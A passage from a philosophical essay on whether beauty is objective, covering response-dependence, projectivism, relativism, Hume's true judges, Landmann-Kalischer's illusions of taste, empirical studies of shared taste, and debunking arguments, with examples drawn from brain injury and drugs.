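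On this view, the drug has changed which response sunsets elicit, but that doesn't settle which response they merit. If they merit admiration, then people can no longer recognise this, just as they might have lost the ability to see differences in wavelength. McDowell doesn't think either loss would make the quality unreal. He also denies that we must already be right about everything, since our understanding of value is "a work in progress". So the seventeenth-century writers might have been wrong about mountains, but our liking mountains isn't a good enough reason to think so.

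Appealing to merit is also the best response-dependent reply to the argument from distortion, because strokes, electrodes and drugs are evidence only about what causes our responses. But what does it mean for a sunset to merit admiration? If it means that most people admire the sunset, we are back to causes. It can't mean that admiring the sunset would do us good, because a billionaire might offer you a fortune to admire a hideous vase, and that wouldn't make the vase more beautiful. It is much more plausible that admiration is the correct response because the sunset is beautiful, but then we have explained beauty in terms of merit and merit in terms of beauty.

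Rossi and Tappolet, in *The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism*, accept that accounts of this kind are circular but argue that they can still be informative. They follow David Wiggins, whose "sensible subjectivism" sought to explain values by showing how they are involved with our feelings, without defining either in terms of the other. Similarly, you can't fully explain buying without mentioning selling, or the other way round, but someone who learns how the two are connected has still learned something. Rossi and Tappolet add that we have nothing more basic to go on than our admiration in finding out whether someone is admirable.

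Johnston (2001) raises a stricter objection in *The Authority of Affect*. If being beautiful just *is* being disposed to appear beautiful to us, then the property of being beautiful includes a relation to itself, so it is one of its own parts. Wiggins can avoid this objection because he isn't trying to break beauty down into parts. But if beauty isn't identical to any power to affect us, it is less clear in what sense it depends on our responses. Rossi and Tappolet conclude that only our *concepts* of value depend on responses, and that the facts about value are objective. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, finds a similar tension in McDowell, who on one interpretation secures the reality of values without answering the sceptic, and on another answers the sceptic but puts their reality at risk.

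So McDowell's distinction is still circular, and this circularity is a problem when we want to settle a dispute. People before and after taking the drug can both say that their own response is the merited one, and we can't use the account to choose between them.

People's other judgements can sometimes give us reason to doubt their disgust at sunsets, even if we don't assume that sunsets are beautiful. Suppose that after taking the drug, people still admire the same bands of red and gold in a Turner painting, or in a photograph they are told shows a distant nebula. They find the colours ugly only when they believe they are looking at a sunset, and they can't say why. That would be a good reason to think that their disgust has little to do with how the sky looks. But a more thorough drug could change all their related tastes at once and leave them consistent, and then we would have no such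 evidence against them.

### Projectivism and error theory

Projectivists think that people project beauty onto things and never perceive it. Hume described taste as "gilding or staining" natural objects with colours borrowed from our feelings. George Santayana, in *The Sense of Beauty* (1896), defined beauty as pleasure that we regard as the quality of a thing. On this view, the drug made people project unpleasant feelings onto sunsets instead of pleasant ones, but it didn't stop them from perceiving beauty in the sky, because there was never any there.

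Projectivist theories will appeal most to sceptics about beauty, but the neurological evidence gives us little reason to adopt them. Although the evidence fits projectivism well, it fits response-dependence equally well, and robust realists can accept it too.

Error theorists add that our judgements of beauty are false. J. L. Mackie defended this view about morality in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) and extended it to aesthetics. He thought that ordinary value judgements are about objective values and that no such values exist. If he was right, sunsets were not beautiful before the drug and are not ugly now. His best-known reason was that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", because just knowing about them would make us pursue them. This argument does not depend on illusions or injuries, and it would be just as strong if everyone's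 responses had always agreed.

Error theory also depends on what people mean when they call something beautiful. If someone who calls a sunset beautiful only means that it pleases people like them, the judgement may well be true. In the survey by Cova and colleagues, few people said that only one side of a disagreement about beauty was correct. Evers warns that such answers may not reveal what people mean in ordinary conversation. But if most people don't take beauty to be objective, fewer judgements of beauty contain the error Mackie describes.

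Other projectivists don't think our judgments of beauty are mistaken. Simon Blackburn, for instance, thinks that we project our attitudes but can still be entitled to talk about truth. He could say that sunsets would be beautiful even if a drug turned everyone against them. In saying this, he would be expressing his present admiration for sunsets and his disapproval of the drug.

A cruder version holds that "this is beautiful" only expresses a feeling and doesn't state a belief. Mole (2016) argues against this in *Real Objective Beauty*. It is paradoxical to say, "This object is beautiful, and I do not believe this object is beautiful." But it makes sense to say that an object is beautiful and doesn't move you. Hamlet says something like this about mankind when he is miserable, and the woman could say it about her painting. If calling something beautiful only expressed a feeling, we would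 expect the second remark to be the paradoxical one. Mole's argument shows that people have beliefs about beauty, but an error theorist can agree and say that those beliefs are false.

Johnston objects to projectivism in general because it makes our reactions harder to understand. He imagines having a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise while seeing nothing good about doing it. He thinks giving in to the urge would feel absurd even if it were pleasant. Wanting to stay and watch a sunset doesn't feel absurd, Johnston argues, because our feelings reveal something appealing about the sunset. If the feeling were only an effect of a neutral sky on us, he argues, wanting to watch the sunset would make no more sense than the urge to turn doorknobs.

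This is a good description of what admiring a sunset is like. It is weaker as an argument that the sunset has the appeal we feel, because a convincing hallucination of rain also makes it feel sensible to fetch an umbrella. A projectivist can say that our feelings seem to reveal beauty because that is how projection works.

### Relativism

According to relativists, a judgement of beauty is true or false only relative to a perceiver or a standard of taste. On this view, sunsets are beautiful by the standard people had before the drug and ugly by the standard they have now. In Yudkowsky's notation, B₁ and B₂ are both accurate, and no further fact makes either of them the right one to use.

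The brain evidence can't refute relativism about beauty. But relativists such as Protagoras can't say that the drug distorted anyone's perception. They can say only that it changed people's taste, and that the old and new tastes are each better by their own standard.

Johnston thinks relativism misrepresents what we mean by "beautiful". If hemlock tea gave you pleasant hallucinations and did nothing for your friends, you would conclude that it is pleasantly hallucinogenic *for you*, not that they were missing something in the tea. But if your friends were unmoved by a landscape you found beautiful, you would either try to get them to see its beauty or begin to wonder whether you had been sentimental. Johnston says you couldn't simply conclude that it was beautiful *for you*, because this would conflict with the concept of beauty.

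Johnston is probably right about some conversations, especially between people who care a lot about art. But the survey, in which many people said that both sides were correct, is evidence against his view as a claim about everyone's concept of beauty. Even if we do all talk as he describes, a relativist could say that we talk as if there were a single standard when there isn't one.

Some response-dependent theories may also end up relativist. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes a recurring problem for theories that define value by how *we* are disposed to respond. If nothing produces the response in all of us, these theories may imply that nothing has any value, as an error theorist would say. The alternative is to let value vary between groups, which threatens to fragment it. To judge how serious this problem is, we would need to know how far people's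 responses still differ when they are healthy, attentive and familiar with what they are judging. We can't learn this from scans that only show that admiring a sunset involves the brain.

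## Whose perception of beauty sets the standard?

We need a standard for judging responses before we can say that the woman who had the stroke now misperceives her harbour painting rather than just responding to it differently. Healthy people disagree about paintings too, so we can't simply ask someone who hasn't had a stroke.

### Hume's true judges

Hume proposed a standard of taste in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), even though he thought that beauty exists only in the minds of people who contemplate things. He argued that a man with a fever would not insist that his palate could judge flavours, and that a man with jaundice, which was once thought to make everything look yellow, would not give a verdict on colours. In the same way, each creature has "a sound and a defective state", and only the sound state can provide a standard of taste. We call the colour that a healthy eye sees in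 daylight a thing's true colour, and Hume thought we could do this even if colours exist only in our senses.

Aristotle had also trusted healthy perceivers over sick ones, but Hume gives a reason that applies to beauty. He thought human minds are so alike that certain features naturally please us when nothing interferes. So he can call the woman's response defective without claiming that the canvas itself has any beauty.

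Being healthy is not enough, because a healthy person can be in a hurry, or jealous of the artist. Hume's "true judge" has five marks:

- *Strong sense*: understanding how the parts of a work fit together and what the work is for.
- *Delicacy*: noticing small qualities in a work and responding to them.
- *Practice*: experience of that kind of art, and of looking at the same work more than once.
- *Comparison*: knowing better and worse works of the same kind.
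- *Freedom from prejudice*: setting aside friendships, grudges and the habits of one's own time and place.

Hume illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a large cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

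The woman has had twenty years of practice with her painting, and as far as we know the stroke has not affected her good sense or made her prejudiced. If she has lost one of Hume's marks of a good judge, it is delicacy. She could still pass a test like the wine tasters', since she can find every boat in the painting. But Hume also expected a delicate judge to feel pleasure at a work's finer touches, and she no longer feels it.

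### Is Hume's standard circular?

For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, discusses an apparent circle in this proposal, which the philosopher Peter Kivy set out roughly as follows:

1. Good works of art are the ones that good critics approve of.
2. Good critics are people with the five marks.
3. People with the five marks are people who approve of good works of art.

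If Hume's standard is circular in this way, it can't help with the harbour painting. We would trust the healthy viewers because they like good paintings, and we would call the painting good because the healthy viewers like it.

Kivy replied that we can recognise most of the marks without knowing which works are good. For example, we can tell whether someone has good sense by watching how they deal with a legal dispute. Kivy suggested that delicacy of taste tends to go with being emotionally sensitive in general. He thought only practice and comparison depend on knowing which works are good.

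Windsor accepts this reply for good sense and prejudice but not for delicacy. Hume recommended developing good taste as a remedy for being too easily hurt, which suggests he didn't expect the same people to have both. The radio announcer's neurological case is another reason for doubt. He lost his feeling for music but apparently no other feelings, so his friends could not have inferred from his general sensitivity that he was still a good judge of Rachmaninoff.

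Kivy also thought Hume faced a regress. "Good sense" is a term of praise, so if we choose judges for their good sense, we make one value judgement to settle another. Windsor answers that we can measure good sense against ordinary facts. But this doesn't explain why people with good sense should be better judges of art, and Windsor doubts that Hume's appeal to universal agreement settles the question.

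Windsor's own solution to this circularity relies on the test of time. Homer pleased audiences in ancient Athens and still pleased readers in Hume's London. We can identify such works by their lasting popularity, without first finding true judges. We can then derive general rules from the works and use those rules to test people's delicacy. In Caravaggio's *Supper at Emmaus*, for instance, a disciple stretches out his arms, and his more distant hand is too large. A viewer who missed this flaw but agrees that it is one should admit that the person who pointed it out has more delicate taste in this case.

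This breaks the circle, but the test of time is slow and not very reliable. Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth. The test also can't expose a defect that everyone shares, because the works that survived would be the ones that pleased people with that defect.

It therefore matters whether true judges detect beauty or their verdict creates it. Morais (2009), in *Aesthetic Realism*, takes Hume to mean that they discover the standard. In that case, if the drug in the water supply made every judge find sunsets ugly, they could all be wrong. If their verdict creates the standard, sunsets would become ugly unless we counted the drug as a defect, but we would need the standard to decide whether to count it as one.

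### Landmann-Kalischer on illusions of taste

In her 1905 essay *On the Cognitive Value of Aesthetic Judgments*, the German philosopher Edith Landmann-Kalischer looked for the ways in which anyone's judgement can go wrong, whereas Hume mainly described what a good judge is like.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edith Landmann-Kalischer* (2025) explains that Landmann-Kalischer thought beauty is a property of things in the same sense that colour is. We call a tomato red because it gives us a certain sensation, and we call a vase beautiful because it gives us a certain feeling. Most of her contemporaries thought that we learn only about ourselves from our feelings. She replied that the usual reasons for treating feelings differently apply to sensations as well. Our sensations of the same thing vary, just as our feelings about it do. A botanist studying a flower's anatomy can ignore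 its colour as well as its beauty. Nobody had found the physical stimulus for beauty, but nobody had found the one for smell either.

If beauty is like colour, there should be illusions of beauty. Landmann-Kalischer found a counterpart for each of three kinds of sensory illusion:

| Kind of illusion | In the senses | In judgements of beauty |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Our attention strays from the thing we are looking at | We admire a painting for its historical or political importance |
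| Physiological | An eye or ear is impaired | An emotion or mood affects our judgement |
| Physical | A straight stick looks bent in water | Poor lighting spoils a painting, or a bad performance distorts a piece of music |

A judgement might avoid all these illusions and still be wrong. Landmann-Kalischer therefore also tested judgements by whether they agree with others. Someone who doubts that the stick is bent can look at it again, feel it, ask a friend and read about how water bends light. She proposed four similar checks for beauty:

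1. Does the judgement agree with the same person's judgements of the same thing at other times?
2. Does it agree with their judgements of other things?
3. Does it agree with other people's judgements?
4. Does it agree with what we know about the thing, especially from science?

So judging whether something is beautiful takes a series of impressions formed under different conditions, not a single feeling of pleasure. Landmann-Kalischer later wrote that objectively valid values "are not given, but have to be won".

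Landmann-Kalischer didn't require everyone to agree. A criterion of correctness is useful only if people can judge differently, and she thought a criterion of universal agreement would rule this out. If one person's judgement stays constant and survives a search for illusions, it can have what she called "individual truth" even if others don't share it. Samantha Matherne, in *Edith Landmann-Kalischer on Aesthetic Demarcation and Normativity* (2020), classes her as an objectivist about beauty, though this objectivity is response-dependent.

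### Applying the method to the radio announcer

Suppose the radio announcer had concluded after his stroke that the Rachmaninoff preludes were never beautiful. (It isn't clear that he thought this.) Landmann-Kalischer's method would start by looking for illusions.

A physical illusion would come from something like a worn recording or a bad loudspeaker. We could rule this out by playing him the recording he used to love on good equipment and taking him to a live performance. A psychological illusion is harder to rule out, because a man who keeps checking whether an old feeling has come back isn't really listening to the music. We could ask him to listen on many evenings, sometimes without telling him beforehand what he would hear. The damage to the parts of his brain involved in emotion is a likely cause of a physiological illusion.

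The four kinds of agreement support this diagnosis. His new judgement conflicts with his earlier experience of the preludes. If no music moves him any more, the explanation is more likely to lie in him than in Rachmaninoff, whereas if he had stopped enjoying Rachmaninoff but still loved Chopin, he might have noticed a real weakness in the preludes. Many other listeners still find the preludes moving. As far as scientists can tell, his brain has changed while the notes have stayed the same.

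This suggests that his earlier response was the better guide. A sceptic could object that we have shown only that his new response is unusual and has a medical cause. That's true, but we would use the same kind of evidence to show that a man with damaged eyes is wrong about the colour of a tomato. Landmann-Kalischer claimed only that beauty is as objective as colour.

The method is much less helpful for the man whose taste changed from rock to Corsican singing after brain surgery. His new taste conflicts with his old one, but many healthy people like each kind of music. His surgeons know what they removed, but nobody knows whether it had helped or hindered his appreciation of music.

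### Lord's objection

Landmann-Kalischer hoped that a science of beauty would eventually discover which features of things reliably cause disinterested pleasure, which doesn't come from wanting to own or use the thing. She thought this would provide the "ultimate warrant" for judgements of beauty. Lord (2025), in *To Know Beauty Exactly*, argues there can be no such science.

Lord compares two rules in baseball. Whether a ball is foul depends on where it lands, which we can measure. In a sacrifice bunt, the batter taps the ball softly, giving up their own chance of a hit to help a teammate advance. To decide whether a bunt was a sacrifice, the scorekeeper has to interpret it in light of the score, the batter's speed and the team's tactics. There is a fact about whether it was a sacrifice, and the scorekeeper can get it wrong, but no measurement settles it. Lord thinks beauty is like the sacrifice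 bunt. If scientific laws told us which things are beautiful, we would no longer need taste to find out.

Lord also thinks that Landmann-Kalischer misunderstood why we spend so long looking at things. She wanted people to correct errors in their first impressions, but Lord thinks we keep looking to understand. In Caravaggio's *Basket of Fruit*, for example, nothing in the picture holds up a shoot on the right, and the fruit on that side is less detailed. Lord suggests that Caravaggio was depicting the process of painting, with himself just out of view, removing the shoot. Viewers wouldn't reach this interpretation by checking the lighting and their own mood.

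Lord is probably right that a list of pleasing proportions could never replace a good critic. But this barely weakens Landmann-Kalischer's point about injury. We can measure how much a baseball scorekeeper has drunk and test whether he can see the left side of the field. Either result might be a good reason to ignore his scorecard, even though no instrument detects sacrifices. Science might similarly help us identify bad judges of beauty, even though it can't determine what is beautiful.

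Lord adds that his objection doesn't apply to views like McDowell's, on which a beautiful thing *merits* pleasure and doesn't just cause it. On those views, the announcer's scan is relevant because it suggests that his indifference has a cause unconnected with what the preludes merit, but we need judgement rather than a scan to decide what they merit.

### How far do healthy people agree?

Hume said we could derive an idea of perfect beauty *if* people in a sound state largely agreed. Psychologists have since measured how much people agree, most often about faces.

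In *Once More: Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2006), Johannes Hönekopp showed that the average ratings of two groups can match closely even when individuals often disagree about which faces are attractive. If the ratings of any two people have a correlation of only 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average ratings of two groups of 50 such people will still have a correlation of about 0.96, because personal differences cancel out in large groups. Some earlier researchers had taken the close match between group averages as evidence that people agree almost completely.

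Hönekopp instead separated shared taste from private taste. These invented ratings show the idea:

| | Face 1 | Face 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

The overall average is 5. The average for each face is 1 point away from this, which reflects shared taste. Each person's rating is also 1 point away from the average for that face. If Ana and Ben give the same ratings when asked again, this second difference reflects private taste, and their taste is half shared and half private. If they don't, it may just be carelessness. In three experiments with real faces and raters, Hönekopp found that private taste affected ratings about as much as shared taste did.

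Laura Germine and colleagues reached a similar estimate in *Individual Aesthetic Preferences for Faces Are Shaped Mostly by Environments, Not Genes* (2015). They also compared 547 pairs of identical twins with 214 pairs of same-sex non-identical twins. Most of the differences in people's private taste came from experiences that even twins don't share. If genes explained most of these differences, identical twins should have had much more similar taste than non-identical twins.

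People agree less about art than about faces. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Helmut Leder and colleagues asked 95 women to rate 100 faces and 100 abstract artworks. Private taste accounted for 40% of their taste in faces and 75% of their taste in abstract art. In *Stronger Shared Taste for Natural Aesthetic Domains than for Artifacts of Human Culture* (2018), Edward Vessel and colleagues compared each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's and found more agreement about faces and natural landscapes than about buildings and artworks.

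Some preferences may extend beyond humans. In *Humans Share Acoustic Preferences with Other Animals* (2025), Logan James and colleagues played more than 4,000 people pairs of animal sounds. Earlier experiments had shown which sound in each pair the animals themselves preferred. People tended to like the sound the animals preferred, especially when the animals' preference was strong.

These results are a problem for Hume's view, but they don't refute it, because most of the raters weren't true judges by his standards, and they were rating attractiveness or how much they liked something, which is not quite the same as beauty. The results also affect how we should assess an injury. If someone suddenly finds a face ugly that almost everyone finds beautiful, comparing their judgement with other people's is informative. For an abstract painting, healthy people's judgements differ so much that the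 person's own earlier judgements are a much better comparison.

Where people do agree, their agreement is some evidence that they are right, because it makes some kinds of error less likely. If a hundred people independently admire a landscape, their admiration is probably not due to individual differences in mood, illness or viewing conditions. But they could still all share the same error, just as thermometers from a faulty batch can all show the same wrong temperature. People who like the same sounds as frogs might be detecting something valuable in those sounds, or their ears and brains might have quirks similar to those of frogs.

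People can also influence one another's judgments of beauty. *Perniciousness of Higher-Order Evidence on Aesthetic Appreciation* argues that our pleasure in an object often comes from factors that have little to do with the object. If a museum's reputation adds to everyone's pleasure in its paintings, visitors will agree about the paintings more than they would have without that influence.

How strongly agreement supports a judgment of beauty also depends on the theory of beauty. If beauty is a power to please suitable viewers, agreement among them is very strong evidence of it. For a robust realist, agreement is evidence only if we have some reason to think that our pleasure tracks beauty. Immanuel Kant was stricter than either. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* quotes, he wrote that if a man doesn't find a poem beautiful, a hundred voices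 praising it won't force him to agree, because he sees that their agreement "gives no valid proof". Their praise could still be a good reason for him to read the poem again.

### Could an altered brain perceive more beauty?

The radio announcer seems to have lost something through his stroke, but cases where a change in the brain makes someone seem to perceive *more* are harder to interpret.

In 1953 the English writer Aldous Huxley took the hallucinogen mescaline. In *The Doors of Perception* (1954), he describes looking at a vase of three flowers, a rose, a carnation and an iris. At breakfast he had noticed how their colours clashed, but now they seemed miraculous, and so did the folds of his trousers. Drawing on the philosophers C. D. Broad and Henri Bergson, he suggested that the brain acts as a "reducing valve", which lets through only a "measly trickle" of what we could be aware of,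 enough to help us survive. He thought that mescaline made the valve work less well, so that he saw qualities that were already there.

If Huxley was right, we could be missing most of the beauty around us when we are in Hume's sound state. Huxley's theory is partly sensible, since we do ignore most of what is in front of us, and people in a hurry have little reason to look closely at their clothes. Even Windsor, who defends Hume against the charge of circularity, suggests that some dance music may be best appreciated while intoxicated.

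But damaging a valve that keeps things out should let more in, and brain damage usually makes people perceive less. L.M. did not see extra motion after her injury. Huxley could reply that only some parts of the brain act as valves, but then we would need independent evidence about which parts do. Without it, his theory can explain any result, because we can say that a valve has opened when someone perceives more and that something else has broken when they perceive less.

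In *The Matter with Things* (2021), the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist uses brain injury to argue that value is real. He thinks the left hemisphere attends narrowly, to things we want to grasp or use, while the right attends more broadly and gives us better contact with reality. He holds that we discover beauty rather than invent it, and that we depend mainly on the right hemisphere to discover it. So when an injury to the right hemisphere leaves the world seeming flat or lifeless, he concludes that the patient has lost contact with something real.

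McGilchrist's argument reverses the sceptic's argument from distortion and has a similar gap. The sceptic infers from a lost response that there was never any beauty, while McGilchrist infers that there was some beauty to lose contact with. The loss is compatible with both conclusions. McGilchrist can also point out that patients with damage to the right side of the brain often make mistakes that we can check, such as ignoring the left side of a room or denying that an arm is paralysed. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust the patients about rooms and arms, but a weaker reason to distrust them about beauty, since people can be unreliable about one subject and reliable about another.

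The evidence about which hemisphere matters is also mixed. Bromberger and colleagues found that patients with right-sided damage preferred much the same paintings as healthy people did. The radio announcer's stroke and the surgery on the man who came to like Corsican singing were both on the left.

### Telling enhancement from distortion

To decide whether someone like Huxley perceives more beauty or merely feels more pleasure, we could ask whether he can make finer distinctions, whether his judgements last, and whether he can give reasons that others can check.

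Finer discrimination is the easiest to test. An enhanced perceiver should notice real differences that the rest of us miss, as Sancho's relatives did. Finding more things beautiful is not enough, because a metal detector that beeped at every spot on the beach would find all the coins and still be useless. Huxley claimed that mescaline reveals countless fine shades of colour to which we are normally blind. Researchers can test this by asking people to put very similar colours in order. In a 1963 study, Hartman and Hollister gave volunteers mescaline and two similar drugs. Colours seemed more vivid to the volunteers, but they didn't get better at telling hues apart and seem to have got somewhat worse. This suggests that the drug makes colours more impressive without helping people distinguish more of them.

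Even if Huxley had passed the test, it wouldn't have shown that he was right about beauty. The key in the cask proved that the wine tasted of iron and leather, but not that wine is worse for tasting of leather. Someone with very sensitive hearing might notice every breath a flautist takes and enjoy the concert less.

Stability over time helps to rule out passing moods. If Huxley had thought the next morning that the flowers were nothing special, we would have some reason to side with his sober self. But a brief experience can be accurate, as when lightning shows a walker the whole valley for a second. A distortion can also be permanent, so an operation hasn't necessarily improved a person's taste just because the change has lasted for years. It is also hard to tell whether a person's taste has been stable. Melchionne argues in *A New Problem for Aesthetics* that we are often unreliable about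 our own aesthetic experiences. Someone who says that they have always loved a painting may be misremembering, so ratings recorded at the time are better evidence.

Reasons that others can check are the most useful test. While on mescaline, Huxley looked at a reproduction of a Botticelli painting of Judith and was fascinated by the folds of her skirt. Anyone sober can look at the same painting and see whether the folds deserve attention. If they do, the drug may have helped him notice something that was already there. Hume described a similar way to convince a bad critic, which is to show that a principle the critic already accepts in other works also applies to the work being judged.

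This works only if the other person is capable of responding. In H. G. Wells's story *The Country of the Blind*, a sighted man arrives in a valley where nobody has been able to see for generations, and a doctor there decides that his eyes are diseased and should be surgically removed. The man could prove that he can see, for instance by reporting what people are doing on the other side of a field. But he couldn't prove that the mountains are beautiful, because none of his predictions would depend on their beauty. If an altered brain revealed a kind of beauty that no ordinary brain could respond to, the rest of us would be in the villagers' position. We might be able to confirm that the person was detecting something, but not that it was beautiful.

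The tests also fail when two people notice all the same features, judge consistently and give sensible reasons, but still enjoy different things. Hume accepted that some such differences are "blameless", as when a man's favourite author is Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. A sudden new love of Corsican singing could be blameless too.

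## Is there a stronger argument from psychology against objective beauty?

A sceptic could give up every argument based on strokes, electrodes and illusions and still have a case against beauty. If psychologists could explain why people find things beautiful without mentioning beauty, just as we can explain why cows die without mentioning witches, the sceptic could argue as follows:

1. We can fully explain why people judge things to be beautiful without assuming that anything is beautiful.
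2. We have no independent way to check whether these judgements are right.
3. If both of these claims are true, we aren't justified in believing that anything is beautiful.
4. So we aren't justified in believing that anything is beautiful.

The parity argument doesn't refute this argument. People need their brains to see tea flowing from a pot, but we can't explain why they see it flowing without also mentioning that it flows. The sceptic also avoids the genetic fallacy, because the conclusion is about what we are justified in believing. The harbour painting might still be beautiful, just as it might be raining in Bergen however the coin lands.

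This is a debunking argument. Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, lists debates about colour, logic, morality, religion and even ordinary objects in which philosophers have also used arguments of this type.

### Can anything check a judgement of beauty?

If you doubt that a wheel is round, you can run your hand along its rim, compare it with a circle drawn with a compass, or roll it down a hill. These tests can fail in different ways, so it would be a strange coincidence if they all gave the same wrong result. L.M. could use hearing and touch to detect movements she couldn't see.

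We seem to have no independent check of this kind for beauty. We can't confirm by touch that a painting is beautiful. Other people's opinions help to rule out carelessness and passing moods, but those people are using the same kind of ability that we are trying to check. Relying on their agreement resembles an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

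People have tried to measure beauty with formulas, such as the mathematician George Birkhoff's 1933 proposal to divide a thing's order by its complexity. But if his formula ranked a bathroom tile above the Taj Mahal, we would reject the formula rather than change our minds about which is more beautiful.

This might only show that the science of beauty is young. The first people to make thermometers had to trust them partly because the readings rose when things felt hotter. Scientists later came to trust thermometers more than their own skin. They could do this because heat also melts wax, boils water and makes mercury expand, and they could compare these effects with one another. But a vase's beauty makes no difference to how fast it falls, and beauty in general doesn't seem to affect anything except creatures that can appreciate it.

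A possible exception is science, since some physicists treat a theory's beauty as a sign that it is true. If they were right, experiments would provide an indirect check on their sense of beauty. But the psychologist Norbert Schwarz points out in *On judgments of truth & beauty* that many beautiful theories have turned out to be wrong. Johannes Kepler, for instance, once fitted the planets' orbits between nested regular solids. Even if physicists' taste were an excellent guide to truth, they might be detecting only something like simplicity.

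The missing check isn't enough on its own to discredit judgements of beauty. We can't check our ability to reason without reasoning, and few people give up reasoning because of this. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, gives the missing check a more limited role in an argument about morality, where it matters if we already have good reason to think an ability developed for some purpose other than forming true beliefs. So the sceptic also needs premise 1, or something like it.

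### Harman's test

In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested a way to test claims like premise 1. A physicist sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of charged particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of her thought includes a proton that left the trail. Now suppose you see some children setting fire to a cat and think that what they are doing is wrong. To explain your thought, we need to mention the cat, the fire and your moral outlook, but apparently not the fact that it *is* wrong, since you would have thought so anyway.

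Beauty seems to fail the test in the same way. We could explain why the woman admired her harbour painting before the stroke by mentioning the curve of the sea wall, the lit window, her eyes, her brain and her upbringing. Adding that the painting was beautiful does not seem to explain anything more.

One reply is that we have already mentioned the painting's beauty under another name. A man might explain why he was late by listing the position and speed of each of the four hundred cars in front of him. He would have described a traffic jam without using the words, because a traffic jam consists of slow cars packed close together. If the painting's beauty consists in how its shapes and colours fit together, an explanation in terms of those shapes and colours includes its beauty.

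However, this reply can't work for everything people believe in. Someone could say that a witch is just an unpopular old woman who sells herbs, since those features explain why her neighbours accused her. But this isn't what the neighbours meant, because a witch has to have magical powers. Similarly, if a beautiful thing has to *deserve* admiration, it isn't enough to point to the features that cause people to admire it. We would also need a reason to think those features make admiration the right response.

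A different reply is that beauty explains things at a higher level. The philosopher Hilary Putnam asked why a square peg won't go through a round hole that is only as wide as the peg's side. It is better to answer that the peg's diagonal is longer than the hole is wide than to describe the movements of all the particles in the peg and the board, because the first answer also explains why a steel or ice peg would get stuck. Likewise, a tune may survive for three centuries in versions for choir, fiddle and brass band. "It's a beautiful tune" might explain why people kept playing it better than a list of the sounds in each performance, which would leave out what the performances have in common.

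The sceptic will answer that "people enjoy the tune" explains this equally well. If beauty is response-dependent, the two explanations aren't really rivals, because being beautiful more or less *is* having the power to give people this kind of enjoyment. Robust realists can't give this reply, and those who agree with Evers that beauty has no effects can't use beauty to explain anything.

They could object that Harman's test is too strict. Given the evidence, the physicist *ought* to believe there was a proton. But this fact about what she ought to believe didn't produce the vapour trail, and we don't seem to need it to explain her thought. If we may believe only in facts that help explain our observations, we might have to give up the standards of good reasoning that led us to the test. This is a reasonable objection to using the test on its own, but it doesn't give us any reason to think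 our judgements of beauty are accurate.

### Predicting ratings from pictures

In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) tested how much of people's response to a picture can be predicted from the picture. They used neural networks that other researchers had trained for visual tasks such as recognising objects, but not to predict feelings. They gave each network hundreds of pictures, recorded its internal activity, and worked out a simple formula to predict people's average rating of each picture from that activity. They always tested the formula on a picture they had left out when working it out.

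Conwell and colleagues had two sets of pictures. For the larger set, of 900 images, the predictions of a typical object-recognition network had a correlation of about 0.75 with people's average ratings of beauty. No prediction could be perfect, because the averages would change slightly with a different group of people. A correlation between two such groups would be about 0.99. Squaring both figures and dividing one by the other gives the share of the explainable variation in ratings that the network accounts for:

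0.746² ÷ 0.989² ≈ 0.57

The best network that had learned only from images reached 73%, averaged across ratings of beauty, pleasantness and emotional intensity.

This is strong evidence against the view that finding things beautiful has little to do with what we are looking at. But it is stronger for faces than for art. In the second set of pictures, the average correlation was 0.88 for faces and 0.45 for art, which people also agreed about least. Predictions were worse for individuals than for groups, with an average correlation of 0.43 for beauty. For one unusual person, they were slightly worse than guessing.

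Conwell and colleagues predicted the ratings without giving the networks any information about which pictures were really beautiful. A sceptic might say that the result therefore supports premise 1, but an explanation can leave out a word without leaving out what the word refers to. Some of the networks were also trained without being told which pictures contained faces or dogs, and they predicted the ratings about as well as the others did, but this doesn't suggest that the pictures contained no faces or dogs.

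The result doesn't support robust realism either. Conwell and colleagues fitted the formulas to human ratings, so, like the models of smell, the formulas may only describe how people respond. If everyone took the drug that makes sunsets look ugly, researchers could fit a new formula to the new ratings, perhaps just as well.

The result fits best with the view that beauty is response-dependent. Formulas based on landscapes in one set of pictures predicted ratings of landscapes in the other fairly well, with correlations of about 0.45. But formulas based on faces were almost useless for the other set, with an average correlation of 0.055. The features that make a face beautiful are apparently very different from those that make a valley beautiful, and may have nothing in common with them except that people respond to both in similar ways.

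### Shovels, snow and easy sounds

Some influences on our judgements seem to have nothing to do with beauty. Schwarz reports that a drawing of a shovel looks prettier to people who have just come across the word "snow", as long as they live somewhere snowy enough to connect the two. He attributes this to *processing fluency*, how easily the mind handles something. The word makes the shovel easier to recognise, this ease feels pleasant, and people mistake that pleasure for a response to the shovel.

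Schwarz gives no figures for the shovel, but Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, describe similar experiments. Piotr Winkielman and Tedra Fazendeiro showed people words followed by pictures, and asked how much they liked the pictures. People liked a picture most when the word named it, such as "dog" before a dog. They liked it less when the word was only related, such as "key" before a lock, and least when it was unrelated. (In this experiment, "snow" was an unrelated word, which came before a desk.)

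Winkielman and Fazendeiro then repeated the experiment with music playing in the background. When they told people that the music might affect their feelings about the pictures, related words no longer made people like the pictures more. When they said instead that the music might affect how easily things came to mind, the words still made people like the pictures more. This suggests that the words worked by producing a pleasant feeling, which people ignored once they had another explanation for it.

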